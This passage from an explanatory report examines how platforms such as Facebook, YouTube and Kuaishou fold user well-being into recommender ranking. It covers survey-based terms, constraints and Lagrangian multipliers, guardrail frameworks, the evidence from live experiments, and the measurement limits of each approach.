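The mildest remedy keeps the weighted sum and adds better terms to it. A platform asks a small random sample of users a question about an item, trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and adds that prediction to the ranking score with its own weight. The questions are about satisfaction or stated preference, such as whether a video was worth the user's time, because nobody can say how a single video has affected their life. This remedy therefore improves well-being only if well-being follows from satisfaction or stated preference.

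### From survey answers to a ranking term

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses the method for short videos. Each day, the company asks users in randomly chosen viewing sessions to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale of 1 to 5. It reweights the answers to correct for people who don't respond, converts each one to a yes or no, and trains a small model on them. The model's inputs include the main ranking system's existing predictions, which lets it generalise from thousands of answers a day to any video. Facebook then gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and lowers the scores of those with a low one.

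Facebook previously used rules of thumb to infer people's interests. When those rules identified a video as a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. The old rules classified 59.5% of the rated videos correctly, and the new model classifies 71.5% correctly. Meta's figures imply that about 39% of the rated videos were matches, so assuming that no video matched would have been correct about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. Because the new model relies partly on engagement predictions, it is still likely to miss dissatisfaction that doesn't show in users' behaviour.

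Predictions of survey answers are often weak. One platform reported to the 2024 workshop a typical correlation of 0.2 between predictions and answers. If both are normally distributed, the post with the higher prediction in a pair would get the better answer about 56% of the time. The effect is larger when a platform can choose from thousands of posts. The tenth with the highest predictions would get answers about 0.35 standard deviations above average. Adding these predictions to the score can therefore improve a feed, although their noise is a reason to give them a low weight. Several platforms also told Cunningham and colleagues that one model could work better for some subjects than for others, such as cats and politics, so they might need extra survey answers on some of them.

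Survey answers also depend on the wording. Workshop participants often found large differences between asking whether a post makes the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5, so YouTube has offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

This sensitivity lets companies choose a question for the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform could look for an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change to the ranking. The wording of a survey question therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the weight its answers receive in the score.

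### Surveys, quality ratings and buttons

Platforms can also survey users about a whole session, rate the quality of items, or record clicks on controls such as "not interested".

| Signal | Coverage | Noise | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item survey | Tiny random sample, extended by a model | High | Hard, since users can't choose when to answer |
| Session survey | Sample of visits, with no link to a particular item | Very high | Hard, for the same reason |
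| Quality rating | Potentially every item, but one rating for all viewers | Varies with the raters or model | Moderate, since creators can learn what earns a good rating |
| "Not interested" and similar controls | A few percent of users at most | Clear meaning, but from an unusual minority | Easy, since groups can coordinate |

Session surveys come closest to measuring how the service affects people. Two platforms at the workshop used product-satisfaction surveys to judge changes, but found most effects too small to detect reliably. Some platforms ask users about their last session when they start the next one, which leaves out anyone who quit because the session was bad.

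Quality ratings cover far more material. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how platforms first fought clickbait with simple measures, such as how long a reader stayed on a page. Most large systems later used models trained on examples people labelled as clickbait, which worked better. But such models can make biased errors. Models for detecting toxic language, for example, have misjudged posts in ways that vary with race and gender. Platforms can also check who engages with an item. In 2020 Facebook found that comments that attracted people with different political views tended to be of much higher quality.

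Controls let users state a preference directly, but few people use them. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* reports that platform staff at an earlier workshop put the share at only 1–2% of users. One platform found that better design could raise participation as much as tenfold. Defaults matter even more. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues quote, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

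A platform also has to decide how much clicking a control should affect ranking. On Facebook, choosing "show less" lowers a reel's ranking score only temporarily, according to Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023).

Negative feedback can be valuable even when it is rare, if a model learns from it. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When it used the negative reactions to predict dislikes and added the prediction to its ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. However, people also report or block posts to stop others from seeing them. Some platforms limit how much these signals count, and some have explored giving users trust scores.

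### What a two-week test misses

Adding quality terms to the score can reduce engagement at first and increase it later, as YouTube found with "trashy" videos and Facebook with its own quality terms. At Facebook, the terms against clickbait and against sites built mainly to show advertisements made the most difference. When YouTube stopped ranking by clicks alone in 2012 and added watch time, clicks fell in the short term, but retention later rose.

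Platforms that rely on launch tests of one or two weeks will therefore tend to reject well-being terms that would benefit the platforms themselves in the long run. Longer tests would correct that error, even at a company that cares only about retention.

The published evidence for this pattern is thin, and none of it shows that well-being improved. YouTube's result for "trashy" videos comes from an executive quoted in a book, and Facebook's from leaked documents and a journalist's book. Companies also have a reason to publicise sacrifices that later benefited them. The workshop provides better support, since its participants generally believed that many quality measures improve retention.

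Short tests work well for outcomes that the ranking changes directly. In 2020 Facebook added predictions of whether users would find a post "worth your time" to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Two weeks is long enough to count what people saw, but probably not to tell whether they held fewer false beliefs as a result.

### Satisfaction signals in 2025 and 2026

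The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video and lets them answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those who see it respond. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so someone who watched 100 videos a day would answer, on average, at most about once every 100 days.

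Kuaishou's system learns from survey answers in a separate part of the model, which behavioural data can't overwrite. If engineers mixed the answers into the training data, clicks and watch time would overwhelm them. The system then trains the main model to rank videos that satisfied users above those that did not. In week-long tests on two feeds, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Time in the app rose by 0.4% and 0.3%.

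Facebook also improved both satisfaction and engagement when it added a term based on its interest survey to the score. In a larger test, with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. But companies are more likely to adopt and publish changes that improve both satisfaction and engagement, so these two cases don't show how often the two conflict.

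Kuaishou also checked its question against engagement. Li and colleagues treat the answers as valid partly because satisfied viewers engaged more than usual and dissatisfied viewers engaged less. By that standard, a question would look unreliable if its answers often contradicted engagement, even though the company would learn more from them.

Other researchers use "satisfaction" to mean engagement itself, so a feed that people can't stop watching would count as satisfying. *MTRec* (2025) notes that a click doesn't prove that a user was satisfied, but then gives a 7% rise in viewing time as evidence of success. *NEXT* (2026) reports a 0.53% rise in watch time under the heading of user satisfaction. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) aims to correct bias in satisfaction data, and *DrEM* (2026) to handle noisy predictions of preference. Both report seven-day tests in which the "user satisfaction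 metrics" were retention, viewing and actions such as follows.

"We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable," YouTube director Beaupré said in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90 of uploads in their feed YouTube director says*. He gave the example of a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. YouTube says its recommendations draw on satisfaction surveys and on outside evaluators, who help it judge how an average viewer would perceive a video.

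Language models could supply ratings where users don't. Some participants in the 2024 workshop expected them to make quality ratings cheaper and faster, and Meta says it is exploring them as a way to improve its survey-based recommendations. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to predict, from a user's history, which of two lists of recommendations would satisfy that user more. This avoids bothering users with questions, but if the history is mainly clicks and views, the model is still inferring satisfaction from engagement.

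*The signal is the ceiling* (2026) instead used a language model to predict baseball fans' ratings from what they wrote in post-game surveys. It concludes that predicted ratings should complement survey scores, not replace them, and that the clarity of the text limits their accuracy. About half of the fans had rated their experience 9 or 10, so there were few unhappy fans to test the method on. A platform trying to detect harm would have the same difficulty.

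### The sleep campaign that kept people up

Adding a term to the score can also change what the other terms learn, which may be why sleep reminders increased use of a Chinese short-video platform. According to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, from June 2026, the company had 28 celebrities record clips of generally under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it raised the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users:

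score = usual score + b

Here b is a fixed bonus whose value the company has not disclosed. The bonus stopped applying once a user had received one clip, so the campaign directly changed at most one recommendation per person, on a service that recommends about 400 videos a day.

The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. About 18.5% of the first group received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the second.

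| Outcome | Campaign week | Following weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | Still +3.6% in week 8 |
| Total use | +2.18% | +0.8% to +1.0% in weeks 1–6, then no detectable effect |

These averages include the many people who never received a clip. For those who received one because of the bonus, the study estimates a 93% rise in late-night use. The baseline for that figure is the whole sample, about a third of whom never opened the app at night during the campaign. Leaving those people out lowers the rise to about 60%, which is still very large for one short video.

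The researchers think the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar model the same problem, in which a system must offer niche items to find out who wants them. When users watched the clips, the system learned more about their tastes and began to recommend more related material, which it continued to do after the bonus ended.

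Changes in the feeds fit this account. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations going to games rose by 3.9%, anime by 2.5% and sports by 1.3%, while books fell by 2.4%. The categories that gained most were generally those the system had already been showing to fans of celebrity content. Time spent on live streams, which the video ranking does not control, did not change.

After seeing the clips, people became more likely to watch recommendations of almost every kind. If the clips had acted as advertisements for celebrity videos, the increase should have been especially large for celebrity-related recommendations. The researchers can't fully rule out that the clips made people fonder of the app in general, which could produce the same pattern. Their theory also predicts the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates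 fit this prediction, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Because of the random assignment, the rise in use is much more certain than the explanation for it.

The study did not measure sleep, mood or satisfaction. Some users may have gained from better recommendations, but the campaign failed to reduce late-night use, which was its aim. The bonus was in effect a small well-being term added to a score whose other terms were still learning from engagement. A survey term could have a similar side effect, because it also shows people new items, and the engagement models learn from their responses.

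### Who decides what to measure

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues find that companies usually improve their recommenders by identifying a problem such as clickbait, training a model to detect it, and adjusting the ranking to reduce it. This process can take months or years, and often starts only after the problem is widespread. Problems that designers notice in their own or their friends' lives get attention first. Solving one problem can also create another. For example, optimizing for time in the app instead of clicks reduces clickbait but may increase addiction.

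*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) proposes starting from values instead. It draws on value-sensitive design, in which designers work out what matters to everyone a system affects and build it accordingly. The researchers combined existing lists of values and asked about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, universities and other organisations, to rate them for particular kinds of recommender. The resulting list links each value to possible measurements and design changes.

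A list of values doesn't settle conflicts between them. Stray, Halevy and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer an eating disorder should refuse to show that person the diet videos they ask for. Showing the videos would respect the user's control, but concern for their well-being favours refusing. Any weight the platform gave to harmful diet content in its score would determine which value prevailed, even if nobody had discussed the conflict.

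One way to settle such conflicts is to involve the people affected. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues describe a food-donation service whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities. The system then counted the models' outputs as votes on how to match donations with recipients. The researchers who built the system reported that it distributed food better and that people considered it fairer. Billions of users would be much harder to represent than the members of one charity.

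Better data might also help. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues suggest showing users a summary of their past month and asking them to reflect on it before saying how happy they are with it. Partnership on AI proposes paying a panel to answer questions regularly, perhaps daily, which would show how the same people's views change as the ranking changes. It also suggests scoring whole feeds, since ten worthwhile articles on one subject can still make a poor feed. A paid panel seems the most direct of these ways to bring well-being into the score, because its members could report on their mood and sleep as well as on individual videos.

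### Terms that help users but not retention

A company may leave even an accurate measure of benefit out of the score in favor of other measures. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, shows how a company might choose between survey questions. The researchers asked users in 18 countries three questions about recommended videos and collected roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. They then tested how well the answers to each question helped predict whether a user would return the next day.

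| Information used | Correct predictions of return |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Also whether the video was worth the user's time | 78.0% |
| Also whether it matched the user's interests | 78.2% |
| Also whether the user expected to return for more posts like it | 83.0% |

Meta used the last question in its ranking. The system raises a video's score if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76 and lowers it if the chance is below 0.38. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6%, so users probably liked their feeds a little more. But users who answer this question are forecasting the company's own metric, and someone who can't stop using an app could honestly answer "very likely". Users' answers about whether a video was worth their time are closer to measuring user utility, but they didn't help predict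 whether users would return. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish any longer-term value to users.

Suppose a team tests many possible terms for the score, and their effects on retention and user utility are normally distributed around zero with a correlation of 0.5. If the team keeps every term that raises retention, a third of the terms it keeps will harm users, and it will reject a third of the terms that would have helped them. Better surveys would show the team which terms these were, but it would have no reason to choose differently while it still selected by retention.

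Nobody inside the company has an obvious reason to champion a term that helps users but not retention. Meta calls retention a "tier 0" metric and reports that its interest survey raised retention in every use it has described. Companies sometimes have other reasons to improve quality, and Cunningham and colleagues list advertisers, regulators, app stores, the media and ethical concerns. These can lead a company to keep a term that lowers engagement somewhat, but outside pressure is likely to focus on visible problems such as misinformation more than on a slow loss of sleep.

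Someone other than the platform could also build the feed. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes GreenEarth, a project to build open-source recommenders for Bluesky and related apps. Its developers could keep a well-being signal in the score even if it did not improve retention. But users would have to seek out such a feed, and most people never change even the settings they already have.

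## Holding well-being as a constraint

Unlike a weighted sum, a constraint puts a limit on how much well-being a platform can give up for engagement. The platform still maximises engagement or revenue, but it chooses only among rankings that keep well-being at or above a fixed floor:

maximise engagement(r) subject to well-being(r) ≥ c

Here r is a way of ranking and c is the minimum level of well-being. The platform rejects any ranking that leaves well-being below c, however engaging it is. Companies call such a minimum a guardrail.

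### A weight that the floor chooses

Software often solves such a problem by turning it back into a weighted sum, called the Lagrangian:

L(r, λ) = engagement(r) + λ · (well-being(r) − c)

The number λ is called the multiplier, and it can't be negative. The software finds a ranking with a high L for the current λ, measures well-being under that ranking, and then adjusts the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (c − well-being(r)))

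The step size η (eta) controls how fast λ changes. When well-being is below the floor, λ rises, so the next ranking gives well-being more weight. When well-being is above the floor, λ falls, and it reaches zero if the ranking can meet the floor without extra weight on well-being. The multiplier does the same job as the weight on well-being in an ordinary score, except that staff choose only the floor and the software finds the weight that meets it.

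Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that developers should use constraints whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 did. The multiplier reached 84% accuracy at the target, while the closest fixed weight that met the requirement reached 74%. They concede that a finer search might have found a better weight, but every attempt means training another model.

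They also argue that constraints make a company more accountable, because a team that lowers a floor has to write down the lower number, which other people can check and dispute. If the team instead cuts a weight from 1 to 0.8, it can describe this as routine tuning, and may not know how much well-being it has given up.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a weight may be better than a constraint when no clear threshold exists. This is a serious problem for well-being, because nobody knows what average mood a feed ought to produce. *Multi-criteriality in RS* (2022), a set of lecture slides on recommender systems, lists the lack of clear rules for an "acceptable" loss among the field's challenges. A threshold is easier to justify for a specific harm, such as unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, than for well-being in general.

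### When a floor and a weight give the same feed

Setting a floor on user utility and giving utility a weight in the objective can produce identical rankings. In one version of the two-selves model, content that is harder to stop watching (higher p) is also more valuable (v = 1.5 + p). A platform that maximises session length with a utility floor of 3 chooses p = 0.77 and gets sessions of 8.35 items. A platform that maximises session length plus 1.36 times utility chooses the same feed. The weight of 1.36 is also the rate at which sessions shorten as utility is raised near this floor, so raising the floor by 0.1 would shorten them by about 0.14 items.

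Ramirez and colleagues show that a suitable weight exists if the problem is convex, which roughly means that each further unit of well-being requires giving up at least as much engagement as the last. Someone still has to find the weight, and it stops working when the system changes. In the earlier example of posts A and B, a weight of 1 on well-being put B first until engineers doubled the engagement predictions. Excluding posts with negative well-being would have put B first both times.

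The basic two-selves example (v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.8) is a borderline case because each extra item the user doesn't want adds 1 to session length and subtracts 1 from utility, so the two always add up to 7.5. The table compares floors on utility with a score of session length plus λ times utility.

| Rule | p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 1 | 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| λ above 1 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
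| Floor of 1 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Floor of 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |

When λ is exactly 1, every feed from p = 0 to p = 0.714 gets the same score, so no weight singles out the feed with a utility of 1.5. An engineer who raised λ gradually from 0 would see no change until it passed 1, when the feed would switch from the worst for users to the best.

The multiplier can also fail to settle here. If the software always picks the highest-scoring feed, λ moves up and down around 1 and the feed keeps switching between utilities of 0 and 2.5. λ rises faster than it falls, because the worst feed is 1.5 below the floor and the best is only 1 above it. The system therefore shows the worst feed on about 40% of visits and the best on the other 60%. Average utility is 1.5, which meets the floor, even though the visits with the worst feed are worth nothing to the user. Ramirez and colleagues saw the plain method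 fail to settle in their own example and fixed it by damping the changes in the multiplier.

In other cases, such as post C in the earlier example, a floor selects a compromise that would not even tie for the top score under any weight. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking for this problem in advance requires knowing the trade-off curve near the floor, which means solving the constrained problem anyway.

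A floor and a weight also differ in who gains when content improves. Suppose better videos raise q from 0.8 to 0.833, so the user wants six items instead of five. With any weight λ above 1, utility rises from 2.5 to 3. With a floor of 1.5, utility stays at 1.5 and the session grows from 6 items to 7.5, because the platform turns the whole improvement into extra viewing. To let users share in improvements, the platform would have to keep raising the floor or also give well-being some weight above it.

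### How YouTube keeps metrics above their floors

YouTube has used constraints in its ranking for several years. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that maximises a measure of long-term user satisfaction while keeping secondary objectives above set levels. When the weights on these objectives were fixed, the engineers often had to search for new ones after adding a feature or changing a model, so they had the system update the weights as it trained.

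Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, present a later framework called Automated Constraint Targeting, which YouTube uses for several secondary objectives. It looks for the smallest weights that meet every guardrail:

minimise w₁² + … + wₙ² subject to Sᵢ(w) ≥ εᵢ for every i

Sᵢ is a secondary metric, εᵢ is its guardrail and wᵢ is its weight in the ranking score. Small weights keep the ranking close to the one that the main model would have produced alone. ACT works in four steps:

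1. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube picks two candidate videos at random, shows them in prominent positions and records how the user responds.
2. For each trial set of weights, ACT calculates which video in each pair would have had the higher score. It averages the secondary metric over these winners to estimate the effect of the weights.
3. It tries a grid of weights and keeps the smallest that meet the guardrail. The deployed version does this for one metric at a time.
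4. It repeats the process regularly, for example every day, and does so separately for the live system and for each experimental version.

The random pairs matter because records of the normal feed mostly show how people react to videos that the current ranking already favours.

Suppose a guardrail requires at least half of the winners to have some property, and ACT has four pairs, each with one video that has the property and one that lacks it. In the first pair, the video with the property already scores higher. In the others, it trails by 0.12, 0.35 and 0.6. With no weight on the property, videos that have it win one pair in four. If ACT tries weights in steps of 0.1, it stops at 0.2, which is enough to win a second pair. If a new model then doubles every score, the gaps double too, so a fixed weight of 0.2 would win only one pair, and ACT would raise the weight to 0.3.

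Chang and colleagues tested ACT in live experiments with versions of the ranking altered to disturb a secondary metric. One such metric fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with ACT. The smaller drop was still nearly three times the 0.8% by which routine retraining typically moves that metric. Another metric changed by 0.39% with a fixed weight and by 0.03% with ACT. Across 100 past A/B tests, the offline estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the live changes in the first metric, so they account for about two thirds of the variation.

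The first guardrail metric was a property of videos that Chang and colleagues do not name, and the second concerned the ranking of different video formats. Neither measured well-being, but the results are good evidence that a large platform can approximately maintain a minimum value for a metric while engineers keep changing the rest of the system.

Using ACT for well-being would be harder, because its second step needs a value of the metric for each video. A platform can count likes for each video, but it can't measure changes in mood or sleep video by video. It could use predicted survey answers instead, but the floor would then apply to a weak prediction of satisfaction.

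### Constraints over a whole session

Recommendations also affect what people do later, so some researchers apply constraints to a sequence of recommendations. They use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward over time. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) applied it at Kuaishou to maximise total watch time while keeping interactions such as likes, follows and shares above minimum levels.

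The ordinary Lagrangian method worked poorly there. Every view produces some watch time, but a user may watch dozens of videos without sharing one, so watch time outweighed the rarer signals when the software added them up. Each constraint also needed its own multiplier, and testing each combination of multipliers required a long round of training.

Cai and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. First, the software learns to recommend videos that people interact with. Then it learns to maximise watch time, with a penalty for straying too far from what it learned in the first stage. The table compares live results for both methods with those of Kuaishou's existing model.

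| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lagrangian | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Two-stage | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method did better on every measure, and Kuaishou adopted it. But comments still fell, which Cai and colleagues attributed to a natural trade-off with watch time. The problem statement includes the minimum levels, but the method does not. It again relies on a hand-set weight, the strength of the penalty, which the engineers kept the same for every interaction.

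The live test measured only engagement. The closest thing to a measure of harm was a "hate" button in an offline test, which users had pressed on about 0.05% of views. From past data, Cai and colleagues estimated that the ordinary Lagrangian method would increase its use by 28% compared with a copy of the existing recommender, and that the two-stage method would reduce it by 19%. Signs of harm can be this rare, so a method that neglects rare signals could easily miss them.

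A constraint can also fail because the model behind it treats people's tastes as fixed. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, study a platform that never recommends harmful items, though users who reject its suggestions may find such items elsewhere. They use a weighted penalty instead of a floor:

objective = C − λ · (1 − C) · h

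C is the probability that the user accepts a recommendation, and h is the probability that something they choose for themselves is harmful. If tastes are fixed, so is h, and a higher C improves both parts of the objective. The best feed is then the one that attracts the most clicks, whatever the penalty's weight λ, so the penalty doesn't change which feed is chosen. A cap on harm would do no better in this model, because the most clicked feed is also the least harmful, and if that feed exceeds the cap, every other feed does too.

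The penalty matters once people's tastes move towards what they consume, because the feed then influences h. Chee and colleagues tested this with simulated behaviour based on real film ratings, counting a film as harmful if a parental guide rated it "severe" in any category. For action films, a recommender that allowed for changing tastes had an acceptance rate of 81.0% and a 5.5% chance of harm, compared with 77.8% and 7.1% for the best feed for fixed tastes. The first recommender did better on both measures because it led users towards films that they would come to like and that were unlike the harmful ones.

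Harm may also return after a constraint has dealt with it. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes systems that penalise a kind of content when signs of harm appear and then let the penalty decay. If similar circumstances recur, the system can recommend the same material again, because the penalty was the only thing that had changed. A multiplier that falls whenever well-being is above the floor could let harm return in the same way.

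*Ranking with Long-Term Constraints* (Brantley, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets operators, regulators or users set targets that extend well beyond one session. The system adjusts the ranking to reach each target while losing as little short-term engagement as possible. The paper's examples of targets are fairness, the distribution of revenue and legal requirements. Well-being would also work as a target if someone could measure it often enough to guide these adjustments.

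### Floors on the wrong measure

A floor protects only what the platform measures. In the basic two-selves example, users want five items per session at every value of p. The platform would therefore always meet a floor on the number of wanted items, and could truthfully report doing so, even as extra items reduced utility from 2.5 to 0.

A plausible measure of well-being can be a poor one, as data from Kuaishou show. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato et al., 2025) proposes a method that caps the share of unwanted videos in a feed, meaning videos the user has reported or asked not to see. In a month of data, only about 29% of users did either even once. Among those who did, more than 95% flagged fewer than one video in 100. The controls take several taps, and many people may skip what they dislike instead. A cap on flagged videos would have had no effect for the roughly 71%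 of users who flagged nothing, whatever they saw.

Engagement data does not make up for the scarcity of flags. De Toni and colleagues found that people watched about the same proportion of the videos they flagged as of the ones they didn't. About 8% of the users in the analysis also saw a video again after flagging it, so the platform wasn't making full use of even the few flags it had.

### Averages that hide a harmed minority

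Most of these constraints apply to average well-being across users. Suppose a change raises the well-being of 95% of users by 0.05 standard deviations and lowers that of the other 5% by 0.6. The average rises by about 0.02, so the change passes any guardrail against a fall in the average.

To deal with this problem, researchers have borrowed conditional value at risk from finance. It is the average outcome among the worst-off share of cases, such as the worst 5%. In the example it would be −0.6, if everyone started from the same level. *Safe Collaborative Filtering* (Togashi, Oka and colleagues, 2023) uses it to train a recommender to do well for its less satisfied users instead of the average one. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Singh and colleagues have used it in a constraint that limits users' cumulative exposure to health risks while the system maximises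 positive feedback.

Protecting the worst-off usually lowers the average outcome. In an experiment on recommending advertisements, *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) found that methods with a tail constraint got fewer clicks overall but did better in the worst cases. The experiment measured clicks from each user, so it illustrates how the method works but doesn't show how it affects well-being.

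Effects in the tail are also harder to measure. Each experimental group needs 6,300 survey answers to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations across all users. Only 315 of those answers come from any given 5% of users, so an effect on that 5% has to reach about 0.22 standard deviations to be detected. A platform can detect smaller effects by deciding in advance whom to protect and surveying more of them. Choosing these users by exposure, as YouTube did for the 5% who saw the most "unhealthy" content, also avoids confusing people whom the feed has harmed with people who are unhappy for other reasons.

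Even a tail constraint can miss harm to a person whose well-being drops from very good to average, because that person may never be among the worst-off 5%. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) instead defines harm for each individual by comparing what happened to them with what would have happened under a different choice. This is closer to what people usually mean by harm, but a platform can never observe both outcomes for the same person, so it has to estimate one of them.

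### Margins smaller than the noise

Because ranking changes typically move well-being so little, any useful guardrail has to detect very small declines. Suppose a company will accept a decline of less than 0.02 and collects 6,300 survey answers in each group. The company can apply the guardrail in two ways:

- **Block a change only if the survey shows a statistically significant decline.** A change that really lowers well-being by 0.02 then passes about 80% of the time.
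- **Launch a change only if the survey rules out a decline of 0.02.** A harmless change then fails about 80% of the time.

The choice between these rules matters more than the level of the floor. Under the first rule, ten such changes could lower well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, even though most of them would have passed their own test. The second rule would stop most launches, which few companies would accept. Longer tests and more survey answers help. It also helps to compare users' well-being with that of a holdout group that has missed a year of changes, because small losses add up to a measurable difference.

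De Toni and colleagues build a margin for sampling error into their cap. Their method removes items with low scores until the share of unwanted videos, R, in a test sample of n cases satisfies

n/(n + 1) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the cap. To guarantee a cap of 1% with 999 cases, the share in the sample has to be about 0.9% or lower. With 199 cases it has to be about 0.5%, and with 99 cases it has to be zero. The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the sample, and it applies only to the average. If 10% of users had feeds with 8% unwanted videos and everyone else had 0.2%, the average would be 0.98%, which is within the cap.

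Ramirez and colleagues stress that a constraint met on training data may not be met on new data. They add that weights have the same weakness, so the risk is a reason to keep checking a floor after launch, but not to prefer a weight.

### Floors that do nothing and floors that nothing can meet

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), an engineering paper, describes two ways to set a constraint at the wrong level. A constraint that is too lax never affects the solution, and one that is too strict leaves the problem with no solution. In the basic two-selves example, a floor of 0 on utility changes nothing, because users already leave when they expect less than that. A floor of 3 cannot be met, because no feed gives more than 2.5.

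The multiplier helps show whether the floor is too low or too high. If it stays at zero, the floor isn't affecting the ranking. If it never stops growing, Ramirez and colleagues suggest that the constraint probably can't be met. In that case, engagement counts for less and less in the score, while well-being stays below the floor. Someone then has to lower the floor or find better content.

A multiplier of zero can mean that the floor is too low to matter, but it can also mean that well-being is well above a demanding floor. An outsider therefore needs to know the floor, the measured level of well-being and the multiplier to judge whether a guardrail has any effect. A company that sets its own floor has an obvious reason to choose one that doesn't reduce engagement.

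Setting the floor at the current level accepts whatever harm the feed already does. A platform whose content has a p of 0.6 gives users a utility of 1. With a floor of 1, it could keep p at 0.6 indefinitely, although users' utility would be 1.5 higher if p were zero.

### Guardrails that protect engagement

A company can also make engagement the constraint instead of well-being, as Facebook did with its rule against launching changes that would materially reduce "meaningful social interactions".

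Users can do better under a floor on engagement than under a floor on utility, because what the platform maximises can matter more to them than which metric has the floor. In the basic two-selves example, a platform that maximised utility while keeping sessions at least six items long would choose p = 0.5, the same as if it maximised engagement with a floor of 1.5 on utility. If q then rose to 0.833, the platform maximising utility could cut p to zero and still have six-item sessions, and utility would double to 3. Users would get the whole benefit of the better content, whereas they would get none of it if the platform maximised engagement with the floor on utility.

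Problems arise when a company maximises something else and tests each well-being change against its current engagement. In the basic example, any change that raises utility by reducing p shortens sessions by the same amount. A guardrail against shorter sessions would rule out all of these changes, including those that shorten sessions only slightly. If the company also had a guardrail against lower well-being, it could not change p in either direction, and users would be left with whatever trade-off it had made before introducing the guardrails.

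Short tests make this worse. A guardrail that blocked any change that reduced watch time by more than 0.3% in its first three weeks would have stopped YouTube from lowering the scores of "trashy" videos. Cunningham and colleagues report that this change later increased watch time.

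## Excluding signals and giving well-being strict priority

A platform that uses a weight or a floor may still trade well-being for engagement up to a point. It can also forbid a trade outright by keeping certain predictions out of the score, removing harmful items before ranking the rest, or ranking by well-being first and using engagement only to break ties. Each of these rules has side effects.

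### Facebook's rule for political posts

In *Political Content in Feeds*, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced that Facebook would test ways to show less political content in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States, because users had said they didn't want politics to take over their feeds. By August 2021 the company had concluded that some engagement signals indicated better than others which posts people valued. It began to put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback on it.

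"Less emphasis" meant that Facebook removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares for these posts, according to a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents, quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*. According to Election Law Blog's excerpt from the same report, Facebook also changed how it promoted health content.

Such a rule could plausibly apply to politics and health. Many participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that quality and engagement conflicted more in these areas than elsewhere, and that the conflict was especially strong for posts that spread through long chains of reshares. Two other platforms at the workshop reported modifying their ranking of civic and health content, which could mean anything from excluding a signal to adding a quality term.

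Facebook staff also considered the change "defensible" because it didn't censor viewpoints or rely on software to identify bad posts. However, it still used software to identify political posts, and by 2023 the company was looking at the comments on a post to help decide whether it was political.

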